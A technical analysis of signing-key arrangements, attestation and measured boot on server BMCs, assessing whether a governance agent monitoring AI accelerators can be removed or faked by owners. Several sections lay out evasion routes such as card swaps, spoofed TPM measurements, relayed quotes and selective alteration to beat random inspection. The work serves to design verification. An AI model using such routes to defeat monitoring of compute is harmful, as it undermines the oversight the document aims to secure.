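A signature on the BMC's firmware does not guarantee that the agent can get GPU readings or send reports. For example, an agent on the server's main BMC might depend on a separate management module for those readings. Lenovo's *Remove the HMC module* shows such a module on a board with NVIDIA GB200 chips, connected to the host board by cables. The main BMC's signature does not cover the module's firmware or the data the module sends. The owner also runs the management network, and so decides whether the agent's reports leave the building.

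### Six arrangements of keys

The table shows whether an agent survives four events. It assumes the best case, in which any signatures the BMC enforces cover the agent's files and the settings that start it. "No" means that the owner can remove the agent without anyone else's permission, though an owner may choose not to.

| Key arrangement | Vendor update | Owner's custom build | Re-keying by the owner | New BMC or DC-SCM |
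|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot off | If the vendor includes the agent | No | No keys in force to change | Only if the new part carries the agent |
| Owner's root key from the factory | If the vendor includes the agent and the owner signs the update | No | No | Only if the new part carries the agent |
| Vendor's root key, with a free slot | If the vendor includes the agent | Yes, because the build won't start | No | Only if the new part carries the agent |
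| Vendor's root key, with the slots closed | If the vendor includes the agent | Yes, because the build won't start | Yes, because the owner can't re-key | Only if the new part carries the agent |
| Vendor's root key, with an owner-replaceable second layer | If the vendor includes the agent | Yes, until the owner changes the second-layer key | No | Only if the new part carries the agent |
| Governing authority's root key alone | If the authority signs only updates with the agent | Yes, because the build won't start | Yes, because the owner can't re-key | Only if the new part carries the agent |

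With secure boot off, the BMC runs whatever is in its flash memory. The agent remains after vendor updates that include it, but the owner can remove it by installing a build without it. An authority could ask the owner to turn secure boot on, but this would not make the agent any harder to remove if the owner chooses the key.

An owner's root key installed at the factory protects the server from intruders and from vendor firmware that the owner hasn't approved. However, it gives an authority no more control over an unwilling owner than the authority would have with secure boot off. The owner can decline an update that adds the agent or, if it has the source code, build firmware with the same security fixes but without the agent. This remains true if the owner replaces the key with another of its own.

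If a vendor installs its root key but leaves a slot free, the key protects the agent only until the owner uses that slot. The owner can add a key and retire the vendor's keys, as Mauery described and as the numbering rule recorded by Jeffery permits. After that, the owner decides which firmware runs. An authority that checked servers when they were sold would find them all locked to the vendor's firmware, but could infer little from that about the same servers a year later.

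Closing the key slots stops the owner from changing the keys, so firmware it builds itself won't start. This is probably the most practical arrangement for a national regulator, which could deal with a few server vendors instead of every owner. But those vendors sell to the companies being supervised, and an important customer might ask for firmware without the agent. Large cloud companies may also refuse to buy servers locked this way, since they helped write the Open Compute Project's rule against such locks.

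With an owner-replaceable second layer, as in Engel's design, the vendor's root key covers only the SPL. The agent is protected from custom builds only until the owner changes the second-layer key. The vendor's SPL code would remain, but it finishes running during start-up, so it can't monitor the server. OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, similarly lets each owner choose the application firmware keys without the chip maker's help.

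A governing authority is in the strongest position when it holds the only root key and the key memory is locked. IBM distinguishes the company that buys a device from its "firmware owner", the party that controls what may run on it. Under this arrangement, the authority would be the firmware owner of machines that other companies had bought, and nothing would start without its signature.

The disadvantages are severe. The authority would have to approve every security fix for every model of server, leaving the companies exposed while they waited. If the authority's private key leaked, an intruder could sign firmware for all the servers. The authority could also sign firmware that shut them down. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might plant back doors in a governance system to sabotage other countries' accelerators, and rival governments are unlikely to trust each other with a sole key. Their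 design instead requires several parties to approve an update.

### Replacing the BMC or its card

The last column is the same in every row because a new BMC chip brings different root keys, or none.

Replacing the DC-SCM is also an ordinary repair. NVIDIA lists it among the parts that customers can obtain and replace in their own data centres, but tells them to use only parts it supplies. A card from NVIDIA would presumably come with NVIDIA's firmware, so it would include the agent if NVIDIA had put the agent in its standard image. If NVIDIA had installed the agent only on certain customers' servers, someone would have to install it again.

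Other companies supply cards too. Flex sells DC-SCMs that have their own AST2600, TPM and OpenBMC software. Cloudflare, which runs servers but does not sell them, presents its card in *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023). Antmicro's *Modular open source FPGA SoC DC-SCM 2.1 reference design* (2025) is fully open source, which could allow more manufacturers to make cards.

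A standard card may not work in a particular AI server. The NVL72 uses a smaller card, and any replacement needs firmware that describes the board correctly. No public account appears to exist of an owner putting third-party cards into a large AI cluster, so the difficulty is uncertain. If the BMC is soldered, the owner would have to replace the chip or the whole motherboard.

The rest of the server could in principle detect a new card. HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM* describes a binding between the card and the motherboard that lets the system detect an unauthorised change of motherboard. But an administrator with recovery privileges can renew the binding after a repair, so it protects against intruders but doesn't stop the owner from replacing the card without an authority's knowledge. The check also appears to run on the card, in which case replacing the card would replace the check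 too. The check would be useful to an authority only if it ran elsewhere and the owner could not renew the binding alone.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests another option, physical monitoring, which would use seals and cameras to reveal tampering with accelerators already deployed. Inspectors could use the same methods on the trays that hold the BMCs. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently broken some Cold War seals, but they think doing this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection would be difficult. Each legitimate repair would also break a seal, and someone the authority trusts would have to replace it.

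### Removing an agent from 10,000 servers

The difference between open and closed keys is clearest across a fleet. If the owner of 10,000 eight-GPU servers signs the firmware, its engineers can remove the agent from one build, test that build on a few machines and send it to the rest through the normal update system. Companies already have such systems because, as IBM points out, a data centre has to keep updating its devices for as long as it uses them.

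If the keys are closed, a technician has to work on every server. NVIDIA's *DC-SCM Module Replacement* describes how to replace the card in a DGX B300. The technician switches off the server, pulls out the motherboard tray and removes another component to reach the card, then puts everything back and confirms that the new card works. Lenovo's *Remove the system I/O board* states that only Lenovo-certified technicians may do the work on one of its servers. Lenovo's *Install the system I/O board* adds that someone must then update several pieces of firmware and restore the server's configuration.

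These manuals don't give times or costs. Every input in the following comparison is an assumption, chosen only to show the scale:

| | Owner signs the firmware | Keys closed, BMC on a replaceable card |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering: 200 hours at $100 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Technicians: 2 hours per server at $75 an hour | None | $1.5 million |
| New cards: $300 each | None | $3 million |
| Idle GPUs: 2 hours per server at $3 per GPU-hour | None, if the host keeps running | $480,000 |
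| Total | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Cost per server | $2 | $500 |
| Staff | 5 | 30, including 20 technicians |
| Duration | About a week | About 25 weeks |

Closed keys make removal 250 times as expensive in this example, but the expense alone wouldn't stop a determined owner. If we also assume each server costs $300,000, replacing every card would cost less than 0.2% of the fleet's $3 billion value. A soldered BMC would make the job slower and riskier. If the work ruined 2% of the motherboards, the owner would lose 200 of them.

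The number of people matters more to an owner that needs secrecy. If each of k people has an independent probability s of reporting the scheme, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If s is 1%, the risk is about 5% with five people and 26% with thirty. The true difference could be smaller, because managers might tell the technicians that the work was a routine upgrade. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as one of the larger known examples of this kind of deception. It involved dozens of employees, so a group of thirty can evidently take part in such a scheme, though we know about the Volkswagen case only because it failed.

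Routine maintenance could also hide the work. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly from hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, the example fleet would have about 43 interruptions a day. If technicians replaced one card each time, they would finish in about eight months without opening many more servers than usual. In practice it would take longer, because some interruptions don't require opening a server.

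If an owner has installed the same altered firmware on every server, an inspector who can reliably read one server's flash memory will find it. But the owner could restore the approved image before an announced visit, using the same update system that removed it. Original cards are harder to put back quickly, so a short-notice inspection is more likely to find replacements, provided the inspector can tell them from the originals.

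An owner might therefore change only a few servers. If it altered 1% of the fleet, or 100 servers, and inspectors checked 50 at random, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one altered server. The owner would gain 800 unmonitored GPUs, which is far too few for the largest training runs but might be enough for smaller prohibited work.

### How different owners would behave

If the owner complies but updates the firmware routinely, the main danger is accidents. An engineer might omit the agent from a new build, or an update might rename a sensor so that the agent can no longer find it. Vendors can also cause accidental losses. If Dell had included an agent only in its discontinued OpenBMC version, customers who followed Dell's advice to convert to iDRAC10 would lose it.

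Repairs can have the same effect. An Open Compute Project proposal by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA for transferring control of firmware would normally let a vendor clear the owner's keys during a repair. The device would then go back to relying on the vendor's keys. It might be returned with standard firmware that lacks the agent.

A willing owner can correct such mistakes under any of the six arrangements if somebody notices them. Regular reports from the agent would make them easier to notice, because the authority could ask about any server that stopped reporting. For this owner, closed keys add little and may delay security fixes.

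Petrie and Aarne use the term "covert adversary" for an owner that cheats only when it expects to avoid detection. They include AI companies under domestic regulation and governments that secretly break a treaty. Such an owner would hesitate to delete a reporting agent because the missing reports would attract attention. It would prefer normal-looking reports to keep arriving. If the owner controls the firmware, it could send them from its own program, unless the authority can check what the BMC booted.

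Closed keys are most useful against this kind of owner because they prevent a few engineers from quietly changing the whole fleet. The remaining methods involve more people or fewer machines. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to look for firmware flaws that give them a plausible excuse if caught, and to tamper physically with only a few devices, which they could report as lost. A government could do more, perhaps with hundreds of specialists, but would still have to worry about foreign intelligence services and random inspections.

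An overt adversary, which openly breaks the rules, doesn't need to hide anything, so only labour and parts would limit the owner in the example. With 200 technicians instead of 20, and enough working cards, the owner could finish in two and a half weeks. Petrie and Aarne think a state in this position might assign thousands of experts to find flaws. They say the scale of a physical attack would depend on its success rate, the equipment available, and the time and cost per device.

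An agent that only reports can at best confirm a breach by such an owner that is already public. An agent that enforces rules might delay the owner for as long as it takes to replace the BMCs. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if someone tampers with it. None of the six key arrangements provides this protection, because the GPUs still work after the owner replaces the BMC.

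Koopmanschap and Barten rely instead on keeping all the covered chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors can have the machines switched off if monitoring fails. They consider a complete shutdown reliable even in the worst case, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point. But their analysis leaves out disputes over sovereignty. A government that had openly abandoned an agreement could expel the inspectors and keep the power on.

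### Whether warranties and support would keep owners honest

One reply is that owners could remove the agent but wouldn't, because they would lose the vendor's warranty or support, or a licence to operate. Petrie and Aarne's own standard is that most owners should lose more than they gain by evading the rules, so the agent doesn't have to be impossible to remove.

There is little evidence on warranties. Dell's standard warranty covers the OpenBMC version that Dell signs, but there appear to be no published warranty terms for servers that run an owner's own build. A vendor such as HPE, which sells the ability to run such a build as a feature of some servers, would find it awkward to penalize customers for doing so unless the contract specifically required the governance agent.

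The threat would work best on an owner that depends on the vendor. A hospital or university with a few AI servers may have nobody else to repair them, and would gain little from removing the agent. Larger owners can repair more of their own equipment, but many still need replacement parts from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA supplied parts only for servers with a working agent, its customers would have a continuing reason to keep the agent running. But NVIDIA would have to be willing to enforce this rule against its biggest buyers.

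A covert adversary would also consider the chance of being caught. If discovery has probability q and would lose the adversary benefits worth L, its expected loss is q × L. If the benefit at stake is a year of warranty and support, and that is worth 5% of the example fleet's price, L is $150 million. The expected loss is then about $7 million if five people know (the earlier 5% risk) and $39 million if thirty do (the 26% risk).

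These sums are small compared with the rental income the company might already be giving up. At the assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a prohibited month-long training run on all 80,000 GPUs would forgo about $173 million. An owner prepared to do that is unlikely to be deterred by a further $7 million, or perhaps even $39 million. Heavy fines or criminal penalties would change the calculation, but they also depend on someone discovering the breach.

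An operating licence is a stronger incentive because the owner could lose the use of the whole fleet. If the authority renews the licence only after checking that the agent is running, an owner that removes the agent must either fake the evidence or stop work when the licence expires. The threat is weaker if only the agent enforces the expiry, since removing the agent would also remove the enforcement. A licence built into the accelerator, or a legal ban that inspectors can enforce on site, would not have this weakness.

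## Designs that split signing authority between the owner and another party

An operating licence gives an owner a reason to keep a governance agent, but the owner could still install firmware that fakes the agent's reports. Giving the governing authority the only key would prevent this, but the owner could then no longer fix its own machines. In several intermediate designs, the device checks signatures from more than one party. Some of these designs are already in chips on the market, although they were made for manufacturers and owners, not regulators.

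### Three rules for combining keys

Suppose the owner and the authority each have a signing key. Let O mean that an image has a valid signature from the owner, and A that it has one from the authority. If either key suffices, the rule is

run the image only if O or A

The AST2600's key slots appear to work this way. If the device requires both keys, the rule is

run the image only if O and A

Under a layered rule, each party signs its own part of the firmware. The authority's layer starts first and checks the owner's layer:

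run the lower layer only if A(lower)

run the upper layer only if O(upper)

Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw in the BMC's web server on a Friday evening. The owner's engineers build and sign a fixed image overnight, but the authority won't review it until Monday.

If either key suffices, the owner can install the fix on Saturday morning. If the device requires both, the fixed image won't start before Monday. Until then, the owner must either leave the BMCs exposed or disconnect them from the network and lose remote control of its servers. Under the layered rule, the owner can install the fix immediately if the web server is in the owner's layer, but has to wait if the flaw is in the authority's layer, perhaps in the agent.

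| Rule | Owner's patch, not yet approved | Owner's image without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Either key | Starts | Starts |
| Both keys | Doesn't start | Doesn't start |
| Layered | Starts if it changes only the owner's layer | Starts, but an agent in the authority's layer stays |

Under the first two rules, the device treats the patch and the removal of the agent the same way, because all it can detect in either case is that the authority hasn't signed the image. Under the layered rule, it can distinguish the two, but only if the agent can function from the lower layer.

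The owner can refuse to install a newer agent under any of the rules. Under the joint rule, it can withhold its signature and keep running the last image that both parties signed. Under the layered rule, it can decline to install the new lower layer. The authority would need another mechanism, such as an expiring licence, to force the change.

### Caliptra and joint signing

Caliptra, the root-of-trust design built into the AST2700, uses joint signing for its own firmware. Revision 2.1 of the specification, *Caliptra* by the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, requires signatures from both the owner and the "vendor", meaning the company that makes the chip, which may not be the company that sells the server. CHIPS Alliance dates the first release of the specification to March 2024 and version 2.0 to July 2025.

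When the chip starts, Caliptra's ROM code:

1. hashes the chip maker's public keys, which the firmware package carries, and compares the result with a hash that the chip maker burned into one-time fuses at the factory
2. hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with a second hash, which the owner can add after delivery
3. checks that nobody has revoked the chip maker's key
4. verifies the chip maker's signature and the owner's signature
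5. checks each image against the signed hashes, and rejects the package if its security version number is below the minimum in the fuses.

If the owner's hash is blank, the ROM code skips the second comparison. Writing F for a hash in the fuses, K for a set of public keys, and c and o for the chip maker and the owner, the rule for keys and signatures is

run the firmware only if H(K_c) = F_c, and F_o is blank or H(K_o) = F_o, and both signatures are valid

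Until someone sets the owner's hash, the owner's signature gives no protection. Anybody can generate a key pair, put the public key in the package and sign as "owner", so the chip maker's signature is the only restriction. The specification also makes the owner's fuses optional, so a chip can include Caliptra without a permanent place for an owner's key.

Once the owner's hash is in place, new or modified Caliptra firmware runs only if both the chip maker and the owner have signed it. Either can block a change by not signing it, in which case the old firmware keeps running.

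Raising the minimum version number in the fuses would stop the old firmware from starting. But the chip would then have no firmware to run until both parties signed a newer version, so a disagreement between them could leave the server unable to start. CHIPS Alliance says chip makers must control who can program fuses after delivery, but lets them choose the method.

The specification has no third role for a governing authority. Such an authority could ask the chip maker to sign only firmware that includes an agent, or it could take over the chip maker's key before production. Either would be hard to arrange for a chip already on sale.

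The two signatures also cover less than an authority would want, because they apply only to Caliptra's own firmware, a small part of what runs on a chip. In the original "passive" mode, Caliptra measures the chip's other firmware, and the chip's own start-up code decides what to run. Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra checks the other firmware against a signed manifest before letting it run, but the AST2700 contains version 1.0. A roadmap from CHIPS Alliance (2025) appears to list owner authorisation among that version's features, but jointly signing an AST2700's Caliptra firmware would not by itself mean that OpenBMC was jointly signed.

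### Changing the owner without using up the fuses

An owner's hash in the fuses is permanent, which would be a problem when the owner sells the server. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes an alternative for chips with the newer Caliptra subsystem. The owner's code-signing key goes into a small file in ordinary flash memory, along with a second public key, the lock key. Whoever has the private half of the lock key can bind the chip to an owner or release it.

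The chip protects this file with a code that only it can compute. If R is a secret unique to the chip and n is a counter in its fuses, then

k = KDF(R, n)

tag = HMAC(k, file)

where KDF derives a new key from its inputs and HMAC computes a checksum that depends on that key. The chip accepts the file only if the tag is correct. A file copied from another chip fails because R is different.

Locking the chip to an owner and releasing it each advance the counter by one. If a new chip's counter is at 0, the first owner raises it to 1 by locking the chip and to 2 by releasing it for sale, and the buyer raises it to 3 by locking it again. The first owner's file no longer works because the chip now derives a different key. Each owner uses two fuse bits, while a single root key on the AST2600 can take 512 bytes.

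The chip maker's half of the joint signing rule doesn't change when the server is sold, so an authority that controlled that half could still veto Caliptra firmware however many times the server is sold.

The design also includes a master key that lets the vendor override the owner's lock after a catastrophic failure. CHIPS Alliance calls it the most privileged key in the system. The key appears to conflict with the Open Compute Project's rule against master unlock keys, and an owner worried about outside control would want to know who holds it.

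### OpenTitan and layered signing

OpenTitan, an open security-chip design, splits signing authority by boot stage. Code in the chip's ROM checks a replaceable stage called ROM_EXT against the keys of the silicon creator, the company responsible for the chip's lowest firmware. ROM_EXT then checks the next stage against the owner's keys. According to OpenTitan's secure boot documentation, updating ROM_EXT after manufacture requires the creator's signature on the new version.

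OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes where one version of the chip stores its creator's keys. The OTP memory holds four conventional public keys and four designed to resist quantum computers. The factory locks this memory after programming it, so nobody can add a key later. Each slot's state stays writable, so the creator can revoke a leaked key in the field.

The same document allows for owners that "act as effective Silicon Creators", so a large customer could arrange to control both layers. An authority might instead obtain the creator's role, but only before the factory programmed the chips.

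Ownership of the upper layer can change hands without the creator. In the draft procedure published by OpenTitan:

1. The seller signs an unlock command for that particular chip. The command includes a random number from the chip, which prevents anyone from reusing an old command. The seller can open the chip to any buyer or name one.
2. The buyer writes a configuration containing its own public keys, and signs it.
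3. The buyer installs its firmware in the spare half of the chip's flash and restarts. If that firmware isn't valid, the chip starts from the other half with the previous settings.
4. The buyer signs an activation command, which locks the chip to its new owner.

The draft says that transfers need no "assistance (or interference)" from the manufacturer. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, part of the project's general specification, instead lets either the silicon creator or the current owner endorse the new owner's keys. The creator might therefore be able to hand a chip to someone the current owner didn't choose. The draft is probably closer to what current chips do, because it includes data structures from the source code.

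After a serious failure, a chip can enter a recovery state in which it has no owner and can't accept one. Only the creator can repair a chip in this state.

Whoever holds the creator's key keeps control of the lower layer through every sale, but that layer is poorly suited to hosting a governance agent. ROM_EXT does most of its work before the owner's firmware starts, so, like IBM's SPL, it can't monitor a running server. Before it finishes, it can deny the owner some capabilities, such as direct access to the OTP memory.

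### Separate chips that check the BMC first

OpenTitan's layers govern the firmware on an OpenTitan chip, which is normally separate from the BMC. Such a chip can control the BMC only if the board's designers put it in charge of the BMC's start-up, which makes it a platform root of trust. It then holds the BMC in reset at power-on, checks the firmware in the BMC's flash, and lets the BMC start only if the check succeeds. This would work even if the BMC's own secure boot were off.

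Patrick Williams suggested chips like this in the 2020 discussion with Mauery, because they might handle key changes better than the AST2600. His examples included OpenTitan and Project Cerberus, a design that Microsoft contributed to the Open Compute Project. Google has its own Titan chip, which Engel considered for IBM. A newer project, OpenPRoT, provides open-source firmware for platform roots of trust (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, *MJOLNIR*, 2026).

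One kind of key on these chips verifies the chip's own firmware, and another verifies the BMC firmware that the chip will allow to start. The first gives its holder more control, because the holder can replace the chip firmware that checks BMC firmware against the second.

Google presumably holds both keys for the Titan chips in its own servers. Cerberus and OpenPRoT have no single keyholder because they are designs that different companies can build, and each company decides whose keys to install. An authority would therefore have to ask about each product separately.

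A platform root of trust could apply any of the three rules to BMC firmware, including the joint rule that the AST2600 lacks. Reflashing the BMC would not remove the rule, which is on another chip, but replacing a DC-SCM would usually remove both chips.

### Where an agent could run if the owner kept the rest

An authority might prefer to control only the agent and leave the rest of the BMC firmware to the owner. In the simplest design, the authority would sign the agent, the owner would sign everything else, and a platform root of trust would check for both signatures. The agent would then be an ordinary program under a Linux kernel that the owner controls. The kernel decides which programs run and what data they receive, so the owner could build a kernel that stopped the agent or gave it false readings without changing the agent's files.

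Running the agent on the platform root of trust would avoid this problem. However, these chips check firmware and don't normally measure power, so the agent would depend on the BMC for readings unless the board had separate wiring to the sensors. The agent would also need its own way to send reports, or at least a way to sign them so that the BMC couldn't alter them in transit.

Caliptra is unsuitable for different reasons. CHIPS Alliance keeps Caliptra's scope small and intends chip makers to adopt the reference code unmodified. Putting an agent inside it would add frequently changing code to the part of the chip that should change least.

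The newer Caliptra subsystem includes a second microcontroller that runs chip-specific firmware and stays active after start-up, which makes it a more plausible place for an agent. On the AST2700, one of the smaller processor cores might serve the same purpose if the vendor reserved it and the owner's firmware couldn't write to its memory. Either way, the agent would still need a sensor connection that the owner's software can't intercept. An agent that only had to cut power when a licence expired would be easier to isolate, because it could work with just a clock and a switch.

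### Approval by several named parties

Petrie and Aarne proposed in 2025 that their guarantee processor accept an update only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance had authorised it. Different kinds of updates could need approval from different parties, and an update could change the rules for accepting later ones. The companion overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes a range of options for who could have control, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states.

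Suppose the owner, the authority and the server vendor each hold one key, and a device needs any two signatures. If O, A and V each equal 1 when that party has signed and 0 otherwise, the rule is

run the image only if O + A + V ≥ 2

In the earlier Friday-evening example, the owner could ask the vendor to sign the patch and install it without the authority's signature. Any two of the three parties can approve a patch even if the third refuses.

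The scheme can handle a lost key or a refusal to sign, but not both at once. If a fire destroys the vendor's only copy of its private key, the owner and the authority can sign an update that replaces the vendor's public key with a new one. Until they do, the device accepts only updates they have both signed. If the authority refuses to sign until the owner accepts stricter monitoring, the owner can't install any update, including the one that replaces the vendor's key.

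The following comparison assumes that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, that each party has a 5% chance of refusing or failing to sign an urgent patch in time, and that these events are independent:

| Signatures required | Thief can sign firmware | Patch is held up |
|---|---|---|
| One party's, with no alternative | 1% | 5% |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.25% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% |
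| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| The authority's and one of the other two | 0.02% | 5.2% |

Requiring any two of the three signatures looks best overall, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent stays in place. The owner and the vendor can remove it together, and the vendor has a commercial reason to please the owner, who is its customer. Making the authority's signature compulsory, as in the last row, prevents this, but the chance of delay rises to slightly above what it would be if the authority held the only key.

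Different approval rules for different updates could help. The owner alone might approve ordinary BMC firmware, while changes to the agent would need approval from the authority and one other party. This works only if the agent runs separately from the firmware the owner controls, because an owner who controls the kernel could interfere with any agent running under it.

### What shared control would cost

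The most obvious drawback is slower security fixes, as in the Friday evening example. An authority could reduce the delay by keeping reviewers on call, but they would have to understand the firmware of every server model under its control. If the reviewers approved urgent patches without reading them, an owner could use one to remove the agent unnoticed.

Shared control between countries would be harder to accept. Suppose three governments each hold a key and any two can approve an update. Two of them could approve an update that limits the third's accelerators. The third could refuse to install it, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also suggests that the guarantee processor might block a chip that misses a regular update, for example one due every three months. The two governments could then eventually stop the third's chips. If updates required all three signatures,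 even one government could stop the others' chips by refusing to sign.

BMCs would widen the dispute because ordinary servers have them too. If a vendor used the same signing arrangement across its product range, a foreign government's refusal to sign could also hold up security fixes for hospitals and banks.

An authority's signing key would also be a valuable target. A thief with that key would still need the owner's signature under the joint rule, but under the layered rule could sign a new lower layer that skips the check of the owner's signature on the layer above. The thief would still have to install the new layer, but spies who had broken into a data centre might manage that.

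The usual precautions reduce this risk without removing it. OpenTitan suggests that an owner keep its most important key in an offline HSM and require several people to approve its use. An authority could do the same, although that would further delay patches needed outside working hours.

The root of trust may itself have flaws. MacDonald and colleagues used AI agents to examine six pieces of firmware and hardware design from Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Of these, 37 were in Caliptra's runtime firmware, which the researchers examined with three AI models. The remaining 27 came from scanning each of the other five pieces once.

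The study counts a bug if the code fails to meet one of the project's security goals or lacks a safeguard the project requires. It did not require a demonstrated attack on a real server, so some of the 64 may be difficult or impossible to exploit on their own. There are probably more bugs to find, because when the researchers tested their system on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, it found 10 with one model and 17 with a stronger one.

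These numbers show that a correct signing rule can fail because of a mistake in the code around it. They don't show that open designs are less secure than closed ones, because flaws in closed designs are harder for outsiders to count. Vendors can usually fix runtime firmware with an update, but under joint signing every party must approve it. Flaws in the boot ROM or the hardware are permanent, and an owner that found one might keep it secret as a way to bypass the agent.

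### What fits servers already in use

The AST2600's boot code appears to support only the either-key rule, but later stages can be stricter. A vendor could sign an SPL that requires signatures from both the owner and the authority, or from any two of three parties, before it starts U-Boot. U-Boot would have to apply the same rule to the kernel package, and the kernel would have to apply it to the main file system.

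| Design | AST2600 boards already in use | What would need new hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Either key | Possible if secure boot is on and the new key has a free, unlocked slot | Nothing |
| Both keys, or two of three | Possible in the SPL and later stages | A check by the chip's own boot code |
| Layered, as in Engel's design | Possible if the board has the EEPROM and jumper | A protected place for an agent that keeps running |
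| Separate platform root of trust | Only if the board already has one | A new DC-SCM where the server uses one, otherwise probably a new motherboard |
| Caliptra | Not possible | A chip that contains it, such as the AST2700 |

Joint signing enforced in the SPL is the only form that could reach many existing boards through a firmware update. It depends on the vendor, which could use its root key to sign another SPL without the joint-signing rule. The vendor would also need to close the key slots and turn on rollback protection. If a board shipped with secure boot off, the owner would have to let someone turn it on, and would give up sole control of a server it had already bought.

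## Letting owners re-key but making the change detectable

Joint signing can stop an owner from removing a governance agent, but it also makes the owner wait for approval before fixing a security flaw. The governing authority could instead let the owner install any firmware or keys and require evidence of what each BMC is running. The owner can then patch its servers immediately, and the authority investigates if it doesn't recognise the firmware or keys reported. This approach requires a legal duty to report, but no ban on re-keying. However, the owner may have reasons to falsify the report, which comes from its own machine.

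### How a BMC reports what it booted

Secure boot blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature, while measured boot records what ran, whether or not anything was blocked. A machine can use both. *TPMSpy* (2026), which describes a tool for observing measured boot, explains that each stage of firmware measures the next before starting it. A measurement is usually a hash of the firmware image.

The BMC sends its measurements to a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM keeps them in registers that software can't overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which combines the value already there with a new measurement:

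new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose a register starts at 0 and the BMC measures the SPL (m₁), U-Boot (m₂) and the kernel package (m₃). The register then takes these values:

V₁ = H(0, m₁)

V₂ = H(V₁, m₂)

V₃ = H(V₂, m₃)

If an owner installs a kernel package without the governance agent, m₃ changes, and so does V₃. U-Boot records m₃ before the new kernel runs. The kernel can extend the register again but can't restore the expected value, because that would require finding an input that produces a particular hash.

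Attestation is the process of reporting these values to a remote party, here called the verifier:

1. The verifier sends the BMC a random number.
2. The TPM signs the register values together with that number. The signed result is called a quote.
3. The BMC returns the quote and a log of the individual measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, recalculates the register values from the log, and compares each measurement with the ones it expects.

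The random number prevents the owner from sending an old report again. The verifier must also check that the signature came from a real TPM. According to *Peacock* (2026), each TPM has a unique endorsement key with a certificate from its manufacturer, but can't sign quotes with that key. It generates a separate attestation key for this, and the verifier must confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. Without this step, an owner could invent register values and sign them with its own key.

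### What IBM's design records

IBM's design for the AST2600 applies this method to key changes. As Engel describes it, the SPL measures itself, then the second-layer key it reads from the EEPROM, and then records the position of the security jumper. The SPL measures U-Boot before starting it, and U-Boot does the same for the kernel package.

If an owner replaces the vendor's second-layer key, the key's measurement changes at the next start-up. The verifier can then detect that somebody has taken over the later firmware and check whether the new key belongs to the owner.

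The jumper can let the SPL skip the signature check and start a U-Boot with a bad signature. Engel requires the SPL to use the same reading of the jumper for the TPM record and for the decision to skip the check. If the SPL read the jumper twice, someone could move it between readings, and the TPM would record that the check was on even though the SPL was about to skip it.

The record ends with the kernel package, so the main file system needs the same extra protection as under secure boot. The registers also don't change if an administrator stops the agent an hour after start-up.

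Linux's IMA feature can add measurements of individual files while the machine is running. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes Keylime, an open-source system that collects these measurements and TPM quotes from many machines. The paper also cites experiments by Ruffin and colleagues, who found five vulnerabilities that let an attacker evade IMA-based detection. Monitoring a running BMC this way would help against careless owners, but a determined owner might get around it.

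### Why the owner can't control the first measurement

A TPM records whatever the BMC sends and can't inspect the BMC's flash memory to check it. In IBM's design, the SPL is the first program to send anything. An owner who can sign an SPL can therefore write one that sends the hashes of the approved SPL, key, U-Boot and kernel package while starting different firmware. The TPM signs these values with its genuine key, so the verifier receives a validly signed report that matches the approved firmware.

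An owner could do this on any AST2600 that accepts the owner's root key. With secure boot off, the owner wouldn't need a key. The report is trustworthy only if something the owner can't replace takes the first measurement.

A separate root-of-trust chip could do so on boards that have one, by measuring the BMC's flash before the BMC starts. The AST2600's own boot code can't be replaced either, but it probably doesn't take measurements, since Engel leaves all of the TPM work to the SPL. On most existing boards, the practical option is therefore to keep the SPL under the vendor's key and let the owner control everything after it. This requires:

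- secure boot that is on and can't be switched off through the chip's strap pin
- no root key belonging to the owner, and locked key memory so that the owner can't add one
- a TPM, which Engel lists as optional on servers without replaceable keys
- an SPL that takes measurements, with rollback protection against older versions that don't.

Without rollback protection, the owner could reinstall an old SPL that the vendor signed before adding measurements to the SPL. The TPM's registers would still be blank when the owner's U-Boot started, so U-Boot could fill them with the complete set of approved values.

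A firmware update can't add a TPM to a board that lacks one. Owners would also have to accept that only the vendor can fix a flaw in the SPL, although the SPL is a small part of the firmware.

An owner willing to work on the hardware has other ways to produce a false report. The TPM is a separate chip wired to the BMC, so another device attached to those wires might send the TPM the approved measurements. On a server with a DC-SCM, the owner could move the original card, which carries the BMC and TPM, to a spare machine, run the GPU server with a replacement card, and forward the verifier's requests to the original card. The resulting quotes would be genuine and up to date, but they would describe the spare machine instead of the GPU server.

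Registering each TPM to a particular server would stop one TPM from answering for many servers, but it would not reveal that a TPM had been moved. An inspector would have to discover that in person. However, the owner would have to move the TPMs one server at a time.

### How a verifier would judge a custom build

The strictest method is a list of approved hashes. It suits vendor firmware, because thousands of customers may run the same release. It's more work for companies that build their own firmware. A company with 20 types of server and a new build for each type every week would need more than 1,000 approvals a year.

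The verifier may also be unable to predict the right values reliably for an uncompromised server. *TPMSpy* reports that most boot components lack a precise description of how they use the TPM, and that their behaviour varies between vendors, versions and configurations. U-Boot's source code is public, so predicting the values should be easier for OpenBMC than for closed firmware.

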